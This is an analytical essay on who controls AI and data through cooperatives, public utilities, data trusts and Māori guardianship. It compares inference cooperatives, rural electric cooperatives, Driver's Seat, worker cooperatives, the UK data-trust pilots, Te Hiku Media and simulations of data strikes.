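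Members who control inference still have no say in how developers trained the models they rent. Schneider relies on Chinese open-weights models, among others, and concedes that the models are "still stained by stolen data and dirty energy". A member who finds a Chinese model evasive about Taiwan can pick another one. The cooperative could also add its own instructions to every conversation, but they would not change what the model had learned. Open weights would in principle let members retrain a model, but they would then have to pay for processors to run their own version, because the low price depends on many customers sharing the same model.

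Schneider expects the cooperative to be able to demand more as its purchasing power grows. This is more plausible for the companies that host models than for those that develop them. Hosts compete for customers, and a cooperative with 10,000 members could probably get one to use cleaner power or offer better privacy. The developer of an open model usually receives nothing when another company runs it, so Alibaba would lose little if the cooperative stopped using its Qwen models.

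Members could also offer developers their conversations, which are useful for training. But strict privacy makes it harder to bargain with this data, because the cooperative cannot collect conversations it is unable to read. Members would have to volunteer them, as some users of Apertus do.

Members who are unhappy with the cooperative can cancel at any time and keep their data. Their own programs connect through a standard interface, so they can easily switch to another provider. The cooperative needs its members to report faults and contribute code as well as pay dues.

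### The Public AI Inference Utility

The Public AI Inference Utility narrows the gap between controlling inference and controlling training by offering only models that public institutions have built. Its suppliers are bodies such as national laboratories, universities and ministries. Public AI's *Become a Model Partner* lists the Swiss National AI Institute and AI Singapore as current partners. The utility opened to the public on 2 September 2025, the day Apertus was released. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) compares it to a water or electric utility.

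The Utility runs on processors that public and private partners provide. In its first week it had more than 15,000 users and six partners in five countries, according to Public AI's newsletter. The partners included Amazon's cloud business (AWS) and the Swiss supercomputing centre. AWS says that pooling demand from several countries makes better use of the machines, and a small nonprofit could hardly have served so many people on its own hardware. But the arrangement makes a public model partly dependent on Amazon, one of the companies that public AI is meant to be an alternative to.

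Accounts of who controls the Utility differ. Schneider, who advised its founders, calls it a consumer cooperative. Public AI describes it as a nonprofit project that has Metagov as its fiscal sponsor and relies on money from three funders, including Mozilla and the Future of Life Institute. Such a project needs its users' approval less than a consumer cooperative would.

Public training also doesn't give most of the Utility's users a vote on the models. When EPFL announced Apertus, it presented the Utility as the way for people outside Switzerland to use the model. Swiss citizens have weak, indirect influence over the universities that trained it. A user in Brazil has none, and may have less say over the Utility than a member of the Inference Cooperative has over a service that offers Chinese models.

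### What happened when electric cooperatives grew

A cooperative with 50 members can settle many matters on a video call, but a much larger one would have to rely on formal votes. America's rural electric cooperatives are a useful precedent because they also sell their members a metered service, often after buying it wholesale. Most date from the 1930s and 1940s, and each customer has one vote regardless of how much electricity she uses. Their founders hoped that customers would actively supervise the managers, but Jeter, Thomas and Wells (2018) conclude that this did not happen.

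The Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR), which campaigns for local ownership, reports in *Just How Democratic are Rural Electric Cooperatives?* that turnout in board elections was below 10% at more than 70% of these cooperatives. Its voting data cover 2006 to 2011 and come from the US Department of Agriculture, a major lender to the cooperatives. Even at three cooperatives that ILSR considers progressive, turnout averaged 4%, 17% and 31%. The data are old, but the Groundwork Center in Michigan also describes turnout in northern Michigan as often below 10%. Kenkel's *How Democratic is Your Cooperative?* cites a study that found participation averaged slightly over 6% in cooperatives, compared with about 21% in municipal elections and 13% among shareholders of investor-owned companies.

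The general manager of Delta Electric Power Association in Mississippi, where the board had reappointed itself without elections, took low attendance at meetings as a sign that members were satisfied, according to Southern Changes' *A Question of Power*. He had an obvious interest in thinking so, but he could have been partly right, since members with reliable electricity have little reason to attend. In a poll by the cooperatives' trade association, NRECA (2019), more than half of the members who responded considered their rates about right or a bit low, and 83% had a positive opinion of their cooperative as a source of information about energy.

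Low turnout is good evidence of satisfaction only if dissatisfied members could have done something. In many cooperatives they would have struggled to get on the ballot. The Rural Blog's *Southern electric cooperatives lack diversity among their elected directors, critics say* (2016) describes a study of 313 cooperatives in the South, many of which did not let members nominate candidates by petition or from the floor of a meeting. Across all 313, 90% of the 3,051 directors were men and 95% were white. A later scorecard by citizens' groups found that many cooperatives in the Southeast did not publish their bylaws or let members attend board meetings (The Rural Blog, 2022).

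Challengers who get on the ballot may still lose to proxy votes, which members sign over for someone else to cast. Randy Wilson lost a board race to a large number of them at Jackson Energy in Kentucky, where turnout averaged just under 3% (CleanTechnica's *Being Black Still A Barrier To Rural Cooperative Board Membership* (2016)). Often there is no challenger. Autry, in *Seven steps for effectively handling contested elections*, tells boards that years can pass before anyone contests a seat. In Indiana Connection's *Behind the ballot*, a cooperative urges members to vote even when a race has only one candidate, partly because the election is invalid without a quorum.

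Removing these obstacles might not be enough to get members to vote. At Connexus Energy in Minnesota, three reformers campaigned together for greater transparency and more renewable power, and all three lost. Solar United Neighbors' *Candidates run to put electric cooperative board control in hands of member-owners* credits them with raising turnout by more than 150 voters over the previous year, a tiny gain for a cooperative with more than 100,000 customers.

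A large AI cooperative could make voting easier by holding votes online, and the Inference Cooperative already publishes its charter and instructions for making proposals. But its members have less reason to vote than electricity customers do. A member who pays $5 a month spends far less than most households spend on power and can cancel if she dislikes a decision, while an electricity customer usually cannot change supplier without moving house. Being able to cancel easily protects the members who leave, but the cooperative may lose critics who would otherwise have voted against the manager.

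Low turnout would also make such a cooperative easy to take over. Suppose it has 1,000 members, of whom 50 vote. A company that wanted the cooperative's business could outvote them by paying for 51 new memberships at $5 a month each, or $255 a month in total. Under the current terms, the new members would get $765 of credit in return. A waiting period before newcomers can vote would make this harder. A quorum of 20% would stop a group this small from deciding for everyone, but it would also protect a bad manager if turnout never reached 200. Schneider's account of the second charter doesn't mention a quorum.

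### Universities as members

In June 2026, Schneider's *An inference cooperative for academic AI* proposed another cooperative, with far fewer voters, through which American universities would jointly provide open-weights models to their students and staff. The universities would elect a board, which would hire the managers. The cooperative would rent servers at first, so that costs grew with use, and could buy its own data centres once it could predict demand.

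A university with a large AI contract has much more reason to study a pricing proposal than someone paying $5 a month. Schneider believes the service could match or undercut universities' recent deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, but AI tools produced his financial models and he says he "cannot fully stand behind" them. Students would have less direct say than members of the Inference Cooperative, because administrators would normally cast their university's vote. After feedback, Schneider added that students should choose their own board representatives from the beginning.

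The universities would also take on a risk they can now try to leave with a supplier. Chatbots make factual errors and have in some cases encouraged suicide, and a cooperative that ran them might be legally liable for the harm. Schneider replies that handing the problem to a company is "merely a delegation of accountability", and that several universities together could handle it better than one alone. He also considers allowing only uses approved through a procedure like the one for research on human subjects. That would probably make the service safer, but students who wanted quick help with an essay would go back to ChatGPT.

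## Driver's Seat: a data company owned by gig drivers

Driver's Seat Cooperative ran an app in which American ride-hail and delivery drivers recorded their hours and pay. The drivers were meant to own the cooperative as well as use its app. It pooled their records, showed them where and when they earned most, and sold summaries to public authorities. Members of the Inference Cooperative join together to buy AI services, whereas these drivers already worked under the algorithms that Uber, Lyft and DoorDash use to offer jobs and set pay. Those companies share little of the data with drivers. By late 2024 the Driver's Seat app had passed to a university project.

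### What the app showed drivers

With a driver's permission, the app connected to the platforms she worked for and logged her time, miles and pay. At the end of the day it showed her what she had earned per hour. It also compared her results with other drivers', according to *gig workers find solidarity through data*, a profile of the cooperative by the Mozilla Foundation, one of its funders. A driver who earns little on a Tuesday can't tell from her own records whether she was unlucky or the platform had cut its rates. If a hundred other drivers in her city also earned little that day, a rate cut is more likely.

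Hays Witt, who co-founded and ran the cooperative, argued that the platforms design bonus offers to get drivers to go where they are wanted without ordering them there, since an order might make them employees. The app let drivers check whether such offers were worth accepting.

Drivers who used the app reported that their income rose by an average of 13%, according to Orchi's *Driver’s Seat Puts Data — and Power — in Gig Workers’ Hands*, an article for the Rockefeller Foundation, which also funded the company. This is weak evidence, because drivers reported the gain themselves and weren't compared with similar drivers who didn't use the app. Drivers who found the app useful were also more likely to still be using it when asked about their income.

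Pooling their data gave drivers little bargaining power. Uber has its own record of every trip, so drivers could not withhold anything it needed. They could use the pooled data to choose between platforms, or to persuade a government to regulate the platforms.

### Who owned it, and who decided

Witt and Matthew Schumwinger began building the company in April 2018. A year later they called it a cooperative, but it was formally an Oregon company that they owned, according to Goebel (2019), a report to a San Francisco public commission. It later registered in Colorado as a limited cooperative association, a legal form that allows outside investors as well as working members.

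Drivers held at least 51% of the seats on the Driver's Seat board and were entitled to at least 51% of any profit, according to the Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021). The board approved every sale of data, and members did not vote on individual sales. Members elected their representatives and could withdraw consent to the use of their data or ask by email for its deletion.

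Driver's Seat gave its members less control over their data than some definitions of a data cooperative require. *Data Cooperatives* (2025) defines one as an organisation whose members collectively control how their data is used, while each member owns their own data. At Driver's Seat, the board held the rights over the data. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative for health data, gives its members more say. An ethics board reviews each research proposal, the general assembly then approves or rejects it by majority vote, and each member decides whether to take part.

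Drivers who work ten-hour days might well prefer to leave such decisions to a board. But a bare majority of seats is fragile. On a board of seven, 51% means four drivers, and if one of them sided with the three non-driver directors, the other three drivers would be outvoted.

### Who paid for it, and how it ended

City planners wanted the data because ride-hail cars affect congestion, parking and pollution, and the platforms rarely share their records. In 2021, sales to public bodies were the cooperative's only source of revenue. Its total income is not public, but an early contract indicates the scale. In 2019 the San Francisco commission, LAFCo, agreed to pay $50,000 for the first phase of a survey of gig workers, and up to $250,000 more if it could raise the money. Driver's Seat was one of several subcontractors and had to share the payment with university researchers and a labour group.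 The team finished the survey in May 2020, according to LAFCo.

If Driver's Seat had received the full $300,000, spent none of it, and split 51% of the profit among 5,000 drivers, each would have received about $31. The money from data was therefore never likely to matter much to a driver. The app's free advice on when and where to work was worth more.

The app grew from 2,000 users in September 2021 to more than 5,000 in December 2022, and came to cover over 30 cities. That is fewer than 170 users per city on average, and they had chosen to join, so planners could not assume that they were typical. A data cooperative has to pay for software and recruitment long before it has enough members in one place to have much data to sell. Much of this money came from foundations and social investors, including Rockefeller, Ford, Mozilla and the Impact America Fund, rather than from drivers.

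Perhaps few of these users were owners. They could apply to become members, but the Platform Co-op Directory's entry, last updated in March 2024, lists ten members. It also lists ten workers, so the membership figure may cover only staff. The entry describes the project in the past tense and says its challenges were finding funding and competing for market share. Those challenges are the closest thing to a public explanation of why the cooperative ended.

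By November 2024 the app belonged to the Workers' Algorithm Observatory (WAO), a research project at Princeton University, according to a footnote in *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability, Combat Surveillance* (Hsieh, Rao and colleagues, 2024). On the app's page in Apple's store, *WAO Driver's Seat*, the WAO promises that the app will always be free and tells former users of the cooperative to open new accounts. This lets drivers decide again whether to share their data, this time with researchers, but they no longer elect the people who run the app.

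WAO's website lists a different tool, FairFare, which collects fare data from drivers to work out how much of each fare the platform keeps. The researchers built it with a Colorado drivers' union, and it helped make the case for a state transparency law in 2024, according to Princeton University's *New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency*. Drivers do not own FairFare, but the union helped design it and used the results. This approach seems to have done more to change what Uber must disclose than driver ownership of a data company did.

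### Why members stop admitting members

Workers who own their firm usually have little money to put into it, and if it fails they can lose that money along with their wages. Outside investors can limit this kind of risk by spreading their savings over many companies. When Fagor, a Spanish appliance maker owned by its workers, went bankrupt in 2013, many members lost both their jobs there and the savings they had invested. Fagor belonged to Mondragon, a large group of cooperatives, which found other work for many of these members, but most cooperatives don't belong to a group that could do this.

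Successful cooperatives face a different problem, which the economist Avner Ben-Ner analysed in 1984. Suppose a cooperative has 20 equally productive members, who share $2 million a year after other costs. Each receives $100,000, but they could hire equally good workers for $60,000. When members retire, the others can replace them with new members or with employees.

| Retired members replaced by employees | Members who can vote | Income per member |
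|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | $100,000 |
| 5 | 15 | $113,333 |
| 10 | 10 | $140,000 |
| 15 | 5 | $220,000 |

This can happen without anyone breaking the rules, because at every step the remaining members vote for a higher income. Having fewer members also means that each gets more if the company is sold. If an investor offered $6 million, 20 members would get $300,000 each, but five would get $1.2 million each. This happened at Olympia Veneer, a plywood cooperative that workers founded in Washington State in 1921. By the time a conventional company bought it in 1954, employees far outnumbered the remaining members.

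A cooperative can prevent this with rules that guarantee every worker an offer of membership after a trial period and bar members from dividing the proceeds of a sale. READ-COOP's rule that members can sell their shares only at face value has part of this effect. But members who can't profit from the firm's growth have less reason to invest in it.

### How growth split a drivers' cooperative

Members can also lose control of a cooperative before it makes any profit. The Drivers Cooperative, a driver-owned ride-hailing company in New York, started in May 2021. By that June it had raised only about $300,000, mostly as debt, according to Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021). Its rivals had spent years using venture capital to undercut each other's fares and pay drivers more.

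The cooperative recruited more than 3,000 drivers in its first year but completed only about 700 trips a day, half of what it needed to break even, according to OnLabor, a blog on labour law. That is less than one trip a day for every four drivers. Most members must have earned nearly all their income elsewhere, so they had little reason to watch the managers closely.

In *The Blown Head Gasket Effect*, Tortorici (2026) studied the cooperative through 16 interviews and six months of observation, and found that its efforts to grow split the members' organisation from the platform they were supposed to own. The news site Documented reported in *The Rise and Fall of NYC's Driver-Owned Ride-Share* that drivers elected a board, but it was separate from the board of directors and had limited powers.

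Software also limited what the cooperative could promise. Some drivers joined because of a guarantee of $30 an hour, but the dispatch program the cooperative used in 2021 recorded trips and not working hours, so managers could hardly tell what a driver was owed. A co-founder said in The Workers Lab's *Innovator Update* that the cooperative later introduced the guarantee for drivers who transport disabled passengers, then paused it to become more profitable. He added that drivers now run the New York cooperative. This suggests that members can regain control, although the business now focuses on transport for disabled people and patients.

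Shareable's *Driving change* reports that a sister organisation in Colorado has more than 620 members and another 3,000 drivers on the way to ownership, so about one driver in six is an owner. This could be an early sign of the drift that Ben-Ner described, or it could reflect the cooperative's fast growth. How many of the 3,000 become owners would show which.

### Established worker cooperatives do fairly well

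Two start-ups are too few to judge worker ownership in general, and the wider evidence is more favourable. In *Are Worker-Managed Firms More Likely to Fail Than Conventional Enterprises?* (2014), Gabriel Burdín used social security records to follow firms in Uruguay from 1997 to 2009. After excluding the smallest firms and adjusting for differences in tax, he found that worker-managed firms were about 30% less likely to close than conventional firms of the same age.

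Studies also tend to find that cooperatives are more productive than conventional firms, or find no difference. Ben Craig and John Pencavel (1995), in *Participation and Productivity*, compared plywood mills in the American Pacific Northwest and estimated that cooperatives produced 6% to 14% more from the same inputs. Fathi Fakhfakh, Virginie Pérotin and Mónica Gago (2012), in *Productivity, Capital, and Labor in Labor-Managed and Conventional Firms*, studied French firms and estimated that conventional firms in several industries would have produced more with the same labour and capital if they had organised work as the cooperatives did.

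Workers may earn lower wages in exchange for this security. In Italy, Pencavel, Luigi Pistaferri and Fabiano Schivardi (2006) found that wages in worker cooperatives were about 14% lower than in conventional firms and varied more, while employment was more stable. Members seem to cut their own pay in bad years instead of dismissing each other, which may be one reason their firms last.

None of these researchers could randomly assign firms to a type of ownership. People may found cooperatives mainly where they are likely to succeed, and a study of existing firms can't include those that never raised enough money to open. Burdín's result suggests that cooperatives are rare because few people start them, not because they fail quickly. Starting a cooperative AI developer would be harder still, because it needs far more capital per worker than a plywood mill.

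### Thirteen million dollars per worker

In March 2025 OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion, at a valuation of $300 billion. It had roughly 3,000 employees by that summer. If they had supplied the full amount, each would have paid about $13.3 million. A new member of a Mondragon cooperative pays in about €16,000, usually in instalments, and Cooperative Home Care Associates in New York charges $1,000. At the higher Mondragon rate, 3,000 workers would raise around $55 million, or about 0.14% of the round. Investors got only a minority stake in the round, and buying the whole company at that valuation would have cost $100 million per worker.

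Many OpenAI employees already hold equity they received as pay. A cooperative could also let workers earn their shares, and AI researchers are paid enough to contribute more than drivers can. But paying workers in shares doesn't raise money to buy processors, so the cooperative would still need outside funding.

Borrowing would leave all the votes with the workers, but at 8% interest, a $40 billion loan would cost $3.2 billion a year, or more than $1 million per worker. The company would owe that interest whether or not its next model sold. Lenders would want security, and they could set conditions on spending or demand repayment if the company broke those conditions. If something went wrong, the lenders would make the important decisions instead of the workers.

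Non-voting shares put more of the risk on investors. Driver's Seat reserved at least 51% of profits for workers, so investors could receive at most 49%. On the same terms, a company would have to make more than $12 billion a year in profit to pay investors a 15% annual return on $40 billion. Investors who accepted a lower return would probably ask for other protections, such as a veto over new debt or a right to force a sale after some years. These rights can matter more than ordinary votes, and a cooperative that grants them may no longer be able to refuse a takeover.

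Transkribus began with public money, which need not earn a profit. But $40 billion is about twice the fund that the European Commission announced for all its AI gigafactories. A government that gave this much to one company would expect to influence what it built, and voters could reasonably insist on it, so workers would have to share control with officials. This conflict is milder for smaller companies. OnLabor suggests that cities offer drivers' cooperatives loans and grants, which could come with the condition that drivers keep a majority on the decision-making board.

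Workers at an AI company can be powerful without owning it. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within days. The board belonged to a nonprofit whose stated duty was to humanity, and many of the employees stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares. Their motives may have been mixed, but the episode weakens the case for worker ownership as a means of public control. If employees owned a frontier developer, they would earn more from a quick release, while most people harmed by a dangerous model would have no vote.

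### Cooperative AI projects and the research on their funding

Smaller AI projects avoid much of the capital problem by adapting existing models or managing data. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium, which promotes cooperatively run online platforms, devoted its 2025 conference in Istanbul and its 2026 conference in Bangkok to such efforts. The work discussed in Istanbul ranged from managing shared data to developing alternatives to corporate platforms, according to Co-operative News' *Co-ops and their allies gather in Bangkok to shape AI* (2026). In that article, Trebor Scholz of the consortium says the task for Bangkok is to turn "scattered experiments" into an economy that people can govern together. More than 160 participants from 40 countries were due to attend.

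Cooperative AI has attracted interest but produced few finished products. Transkribus and the Inference Cooperative have working services, and MIDATA's health data platform was operating by 2021. There may be others, because the search by Terras and colleagues, which found only READ-COOP, would have missed informal groups and cooperatives that use AI without offering it as a service.

It is still an open question whether outside funding erodes members' control of such projects. In October 2026 the Platform Cooperativism Consortium (2026) announced a talk on research into how funding, legal structure and governance affect the independence of community-owned AI. The announcement lists questions for discussion but no findings yet. To answer these questions, researchers could compare each project before and after it took outside money, looking at who appoints the directors, which decisions need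 a members' vote and what share of the workers or users are members. That share is the hardest of the three to establish at Driver's Seat.

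## Data held in trust: the British pilots and Te Hiku Media

Drivers could withdraw their data from Driver's Seat, but its board decided on every sale. Members of a data trust would also leave such decisions to others, but the law would hold those people to a stricter standard. A trustee manages something for other people, called beneficiaries, and owes them a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty of undivided loyalty. Trusts go back to 14th-century England, where a special court helped crusaders who had signed over their land before leaving and had no remedy under the ordinary law. In 2019 the legal scholar Delacroix and the computer scientist Lawrence proposed using trusts to give people power over companies that hold their data, in *Bottom-up data Trusts*.

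### How trustees would bargain

Suppose 40,000 users of a fitness app find out that its owner sells their heart-rate data to insurers. Under the proposal, each user would choose a trust whose written terms suit her. One trust might give data to medical researchers, another might seek the best price, and a third might share as little as possible. She would authorise the trustees to exercise her data rights, such as the rights to get a copy of her data, move it to another service or have it erased. The trustees could then tell the app's owner to stop the sales or lose all 40,000 users' data to a competitor. If she disliked how they handled this, she could switch to another trust.

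People rarely use these rights individually. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a study which found that some large organisations had never received a request for access to personal data, although the right to make one had existed for more than 15 years.

A fiduciary duty is stricter than the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. Trustees may accept a salary, but they cannot profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with those of the beneficiaries. If beneficiaries sue, the trustees have to show that they acted loyally and prudently. Putting the burden of proof on trustees helps with the delegation problem, because beneficiaries often don't know what the trustees did.

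The duty also rules out data companies as trustees. Jack Balkin, an American law professor, had suggested that such companies accept limited fiduciary obligations to their users in exchange for tax breaks and other incentives. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a company cannot be wholly loyal to its users while it maximises the value of their data for shareholders. They compare such a company to a doctor who earns commission on the drugs she prescribes.

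A duty of loyalty does not settle what trustees should do when beneficiaries disagree. Delacroix and Lawrence would let each trust decide how much to consult its members, so some trusts would work much like cooperatives and others would hold no votes. They admit that the duty offers little protection if a trustee who loses people's data cannot afford to compensate them, and they leave open who should pay for insurance.

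Competition between trusts would discipline trustees only if people joined and could leave. Delacroix and Lawrence worry that only people who already understand data would join, and consider assigning everyone else to a publicly funded default trust, as some countries enrol workers in a pension. Trustees could then bargain on behalf of many people, but most of those people would never have chosen them. Leaving is also complicated when data concerns several people, such as recordings from a device in a shared flat. Genetic data reveals something about a person's relatives, who may belong to a different trust or to none.

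### Which rights a trustee can exercise

A 2019 legal report for the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, argued that a trust cannot hold data because data is not property. Delacroix and Lawrence answer that a trust holds rights, which need not be property. For example, trustees commonly hold bank accounts, which are only rights to receive money from the bank.

A more serious difficulty is that data protection law expressly lets people delegate only some of their rights. The table combines their analysis of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) with the British government's reading of the UK version.

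| Right | Express permission to delegate | Use in bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Complain to the regulator or go to court | Yes | Works only after something has gone wrong |
| Claim compensation | Yes, though in the EU it may depend on national law | Also works only afterwards |
| Get a copy of one's data | No | Covers all personal data, but the company has a month to reply and can choose the format |
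| Move data to another service | No | Covers only data that the person provided, and only if the company relies on her consent or a contract |
| Have data erased | No | The company can refuse if it has an overriding legitimate interest |

To put pressure on a company, a trustee would need the rights that the law does not expressly let people delegate. Delacroix and Lawrence wrote in 2019 that people could not yet delegate these rights and that legislators would have to change this. But the DRCF, a forum of four British regulators, advised a business that the law does not stop people from appointing a third party to exercise their rights, including the right to move data. *A guide to subject access*, from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, also allows third parties to request copies of a person's data if they have authority to act for that person.

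According to the UK government's consultation paper *Empowering people through data intermediaries* (2026), companies still refuse such requests because, they say, the law is unclear. One of the paper's options is to amend the UK GDPR so that people can expressly delegate all these rights. Another is a public register of trustworthy intermediaries, which might reassure companies that a request is genuine.

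Even with an amendment, the trustees' position would still have a weakness. The EU's Data Governance Act states that data rights are personal and that people cannot waive them (reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 31*, 2025). A member can therefore ask a trustee to act for her but presumably can't give up the right to act for herself. If the trustees withdrew everyone's data from the fitness app, its owner could offer each member three free months in return for new consent. Trade unions face the same problem when members cross a picket line. The rule protects people from a disloyal trustee but also makes it harder for them to bind themselves to a common position.

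### Three pilots in four months

The Open Data Institute ran three pilots between December 2018 and the end of March 2019 with money from the British government. It defined a data trust as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data", which covers far more than Delacroix and Lawrence's proposal. The parties were mainly organisations that already held data and wanted to share it.

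The ODI worked with WILDLABS, a conservation technology network, to examine how to share video and sound recordings from the wild that might help reduce illegal wildlife trade. It looked at food waste data with the charity WRAP. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm that contributed to the legal report, the third pilot, with the Greater London Authority and the borough of Greenwich, covered parking spaces, electric vehicle charging bays and energy consumption.

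Ordinary people had most at stake in the London pilot. The participation charity Involve asked some Londoners about their hopes and fears for a trust that would collect data from heat sensors in homes, according to Involve's *Could "data trusts" increase trust in data?*

The pilots produced reports and recommendations but no working data trusts. Jeni Tennison, then the ODI's chief executive, said that pilots such as the one on wildlife needed funding for a next phase (quoted in UKAuthority's *ODI says data trust pilots highlight potential*). The government's 2026 consultation paper includes none of the three pilots in its examples of data trusts.

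The ODI reported "huge demand" from organisations to explore data trusts, but organisations can explore one at public expense without committing to anything. A supermarket that wants to share its figures on waste can sign a contract with one research group and keep control of everything else. A trust becomes more useful when data has many suppliers and many possible uses. But Involve (2019) found that a trust's legitimacy also depends most on how it makes decisions in these cases, so the founders have to negotiate a procedure before anyone benefits.

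### The Data Trusts Initiative

Pilots closer to Delacroix and Lawrence's idea followed in 2022. The Data Trusts Initiative, based at the University of Cambridge, funded them with a donation from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, according to ML@CL's *Data Trusts Initiative*. Gardner (2022) announced the first two, one in the fishing town of Brixham in Devon and one attached to Born in Scotland, a study of pregnancy and childhood. The question in a later pilot was whether a charity could hold family doctors' records in trust.

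Progress has been slow. More than four years after the launch in Brixham, the trust "intends to manage" residents' data rights, according to the government's consultation paper. It already pools some local data, for example on energy use and the environment. The Born in Scotland project compared a data trust with the usual arrangement, in which a university or hospital runs a study and participants give broad consent at the start. The University of Southampton is still developing another trust, Roberta, for people who want to share their experience of pregnancy loss with researchers.

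In 2025 the UK government asked why organisations that manage data on people's behalf struggle, and received 59 full responses. The government's *Data intermediaries* (2025) lists legal uncertainty, obstruction by companies that hold data, low public awareness and a lack of funding as reasons. Many responses came from these organisations, which have an interest in blaming the law and large companies.

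The consultation paper concentrates on legal clarity and trust, and probably gives too little weight to money. It cites an estimate by the British competition authority that if Google had to provide an automatic way for users to transfer their search data, and another 50,000 to 100,000 people used it, they would gain around £1 million a year in total, or £10 to £20 each. A trust with 100,000 members that kept a tenth of such gains would have £100,000 a year to pay its trustees, lawyers and security staff. It could not easily raise the rest from investors, because trustees who promised investors a profit from members' data would have a conflict of interest.

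Worker Info Exchange has had more success with a narrower aim. It has sent gig-work companies thousands of requests for copies of workers' data. The government counts it as a data trust, although it resembles a campaign group more than Delacroix and Lawrence's bargaining trustee. It supported drivers in a case against Uber and Ola, and in 2023 a Dutch appeal court ordered the companies to disclose more about automated decisions. The drivers had a specific grievance and did not need to threaten to withdraw their data, because the court could enforce their right to see it.

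### Te Hiku Media and 310 hours of speech

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has come closer than any of the British pilots to controlling how a community's data is used. Its legal basis is different from theirs. Te Hiku is a charitable organisation that belongs collectively to five iwi (tribes), according to RNZ, the national public broadcaster.

Te Hiku had about 1,000 hours of archive recordings of Māori speakers and wanted to transcribe them. Transcribing by hand was slow and expensive, but speech recognition software needs enough recordings with matching text to learn from. Te Hiku therefore asked people to read phrases aloud. It contacted every Māori community group it could find, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, and offered $5,000 to the group that submitted the most recordings.

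More than 2,500 people signed up within ten days and read over 200,000 phrases, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. *Chicken-and-egg problem* (2022) gives the total as 310 hours, or about seven minutes per person. One contributor, the educator Te Mihinga Komen, recorded 4,000 phrases. She said one reason people took part was Te Hiku's promise to act as guardian of the recordings while speakers kept ownership of their audio.

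In *Indigenous ASR* (2020), Mahelona and Jones, who lead Te Hiku and its technical work, describe the result as the first automatic speech recogniser for Māori. Cleary's *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (2024) calls it the first for any Indigenous language, which is much harder to establish.

Te Hiku's speech recogniser is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026). If these figures are for individual words, the software gets about one word in 12 wrong in Māori and more than one in six in mixed speech. That accuracy is good enough to make an archive searchable, but a person would have to correct a transcript before publishing it. Te Hiku uses the software on its own archive and offers a transcription service called Kaituhi.

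### Who can refuse a request for the recordings

Te Hiku releases its tools under a licence based on kaitiakitanga, the Māori principle of guardianship. Te Hiku may use the recordings from the campaign only to benefit Māori people. The licence also prohibits using the tools for discrimination or surveillance, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*.

As guardian of the recordings it gathered, Te Hiku can refuse a company that wants them for a purpose that does not benefit Māori. A person or organisation that uploads recordings to Kaituhi remains their guardian. Under Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License*, that guardian decides whether to share the recordings or let Te Hiku use them to improve its software. The guardian has to follow tikanga, or Māori custom, as it applies to each recording.

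Custom allows a guardian to consider things that data protection law handles badly. A family might let researchers use an interview about fishing but refuse them a recording of a prayer, even if both contain the same voice and neither reveals anything private. Custom also gives guardians a lot of discretion. An applicant cannot look up the rule in advance, and a guardian who refuses for selfish reasons can claim to be following custom. Other people who know the custom are better placed than a judge to challenge that claim.

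Guardianship also starts from the group, whereas Delacroix and Lawrence start from individuals who pool their rights. In The Spinoff's article, the Māori academic Kevin Shedlock argues that information about a family or tribe is inherently collective and that individual ownership of data is a "very Pākehā" (European New Zealander) idea. If he is right, one member's consent is not enough to release such information. But a dissenting member who wants to share a relative's stories then needs the group's permission.

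The computer scientist Te Taka Keegan has a Māori voice model that he decided not to release publicly. He is discussing it with the three iwi of Katipa, whose voice the model uses, because he thinks they should be its guardians "rather than the university". He is consulting them before anyone else can download the model, which is the only time a refusal can be fully effective.

Te Hiku's contributors have less formal protection than the beneficiaries of a trust. The five iwi own the broadcaster, so a speaker from another iwi has no share in it. She relies on Te Hiku's promise and on its need for more recordings, which it would struggle to get if it broke that promise. In a community where people know the staff, that reliance may protect her better than a right to sue that she couldn't afford to use.

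### What happens when people withhold data

Delacroix and Lawrence expect trustees to gain bargaining power as they pool more people's rights. Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and colleagues examine this kind of power in *Data Leverage* (2020), where they use the term "data strike" for users withholding or deleting data to pressure a company. The effect of deletion depends on regulators, because a company can keep using a model already trained on the data unless they require it to retrain the model.

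In 2019 Vincent, Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated data strikes by removing some users' film ratings, retraining the software that recommends films and measuring how much worse its recommendations became. They concluded that strikes could be effective. In 2021 Vincent and Hecht simulated users giving their data to a small competitor instead. In some cases, data from 20% of users brought the competitor 80% of the way to the original company's best performance.

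If a fifth of the data is enough for 80% of the benefit, a competitor could gain a lot from a fairly small transfer of data, but a company could lose four fifths of its data to a strike and keep most of its advantage. Trustees might therefore achieve more by moving data to a competitor than by having it erased.

These simulations predate ChatGPT, and large language models have far more data to fall back on. A formula that researchers at DeepMind published in 2022 gives a rough idea of the effect. It estimates a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, as

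L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The table applies it to a model the size of the larger Apertus 1.0, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, and assumes that people withhold a random share of the text.

| Share of text withheld | Predicted loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.857 | – |
| 10% | 1.860 | 0.1% |
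| 30% | 1.866 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1.875 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1.934 | 4.1% |

The developer could make up for a strike that withheld 30% of the text by training a model about 40% larger. Training would cost roughly the same because the larger model would be trained on less text, but running it would cost more. The researchers fitted the formula to smaller models, so the exact numbers are uncertain. But hardly any real campaign could persuade the people who wrote 30% of the text on the internet to take part.

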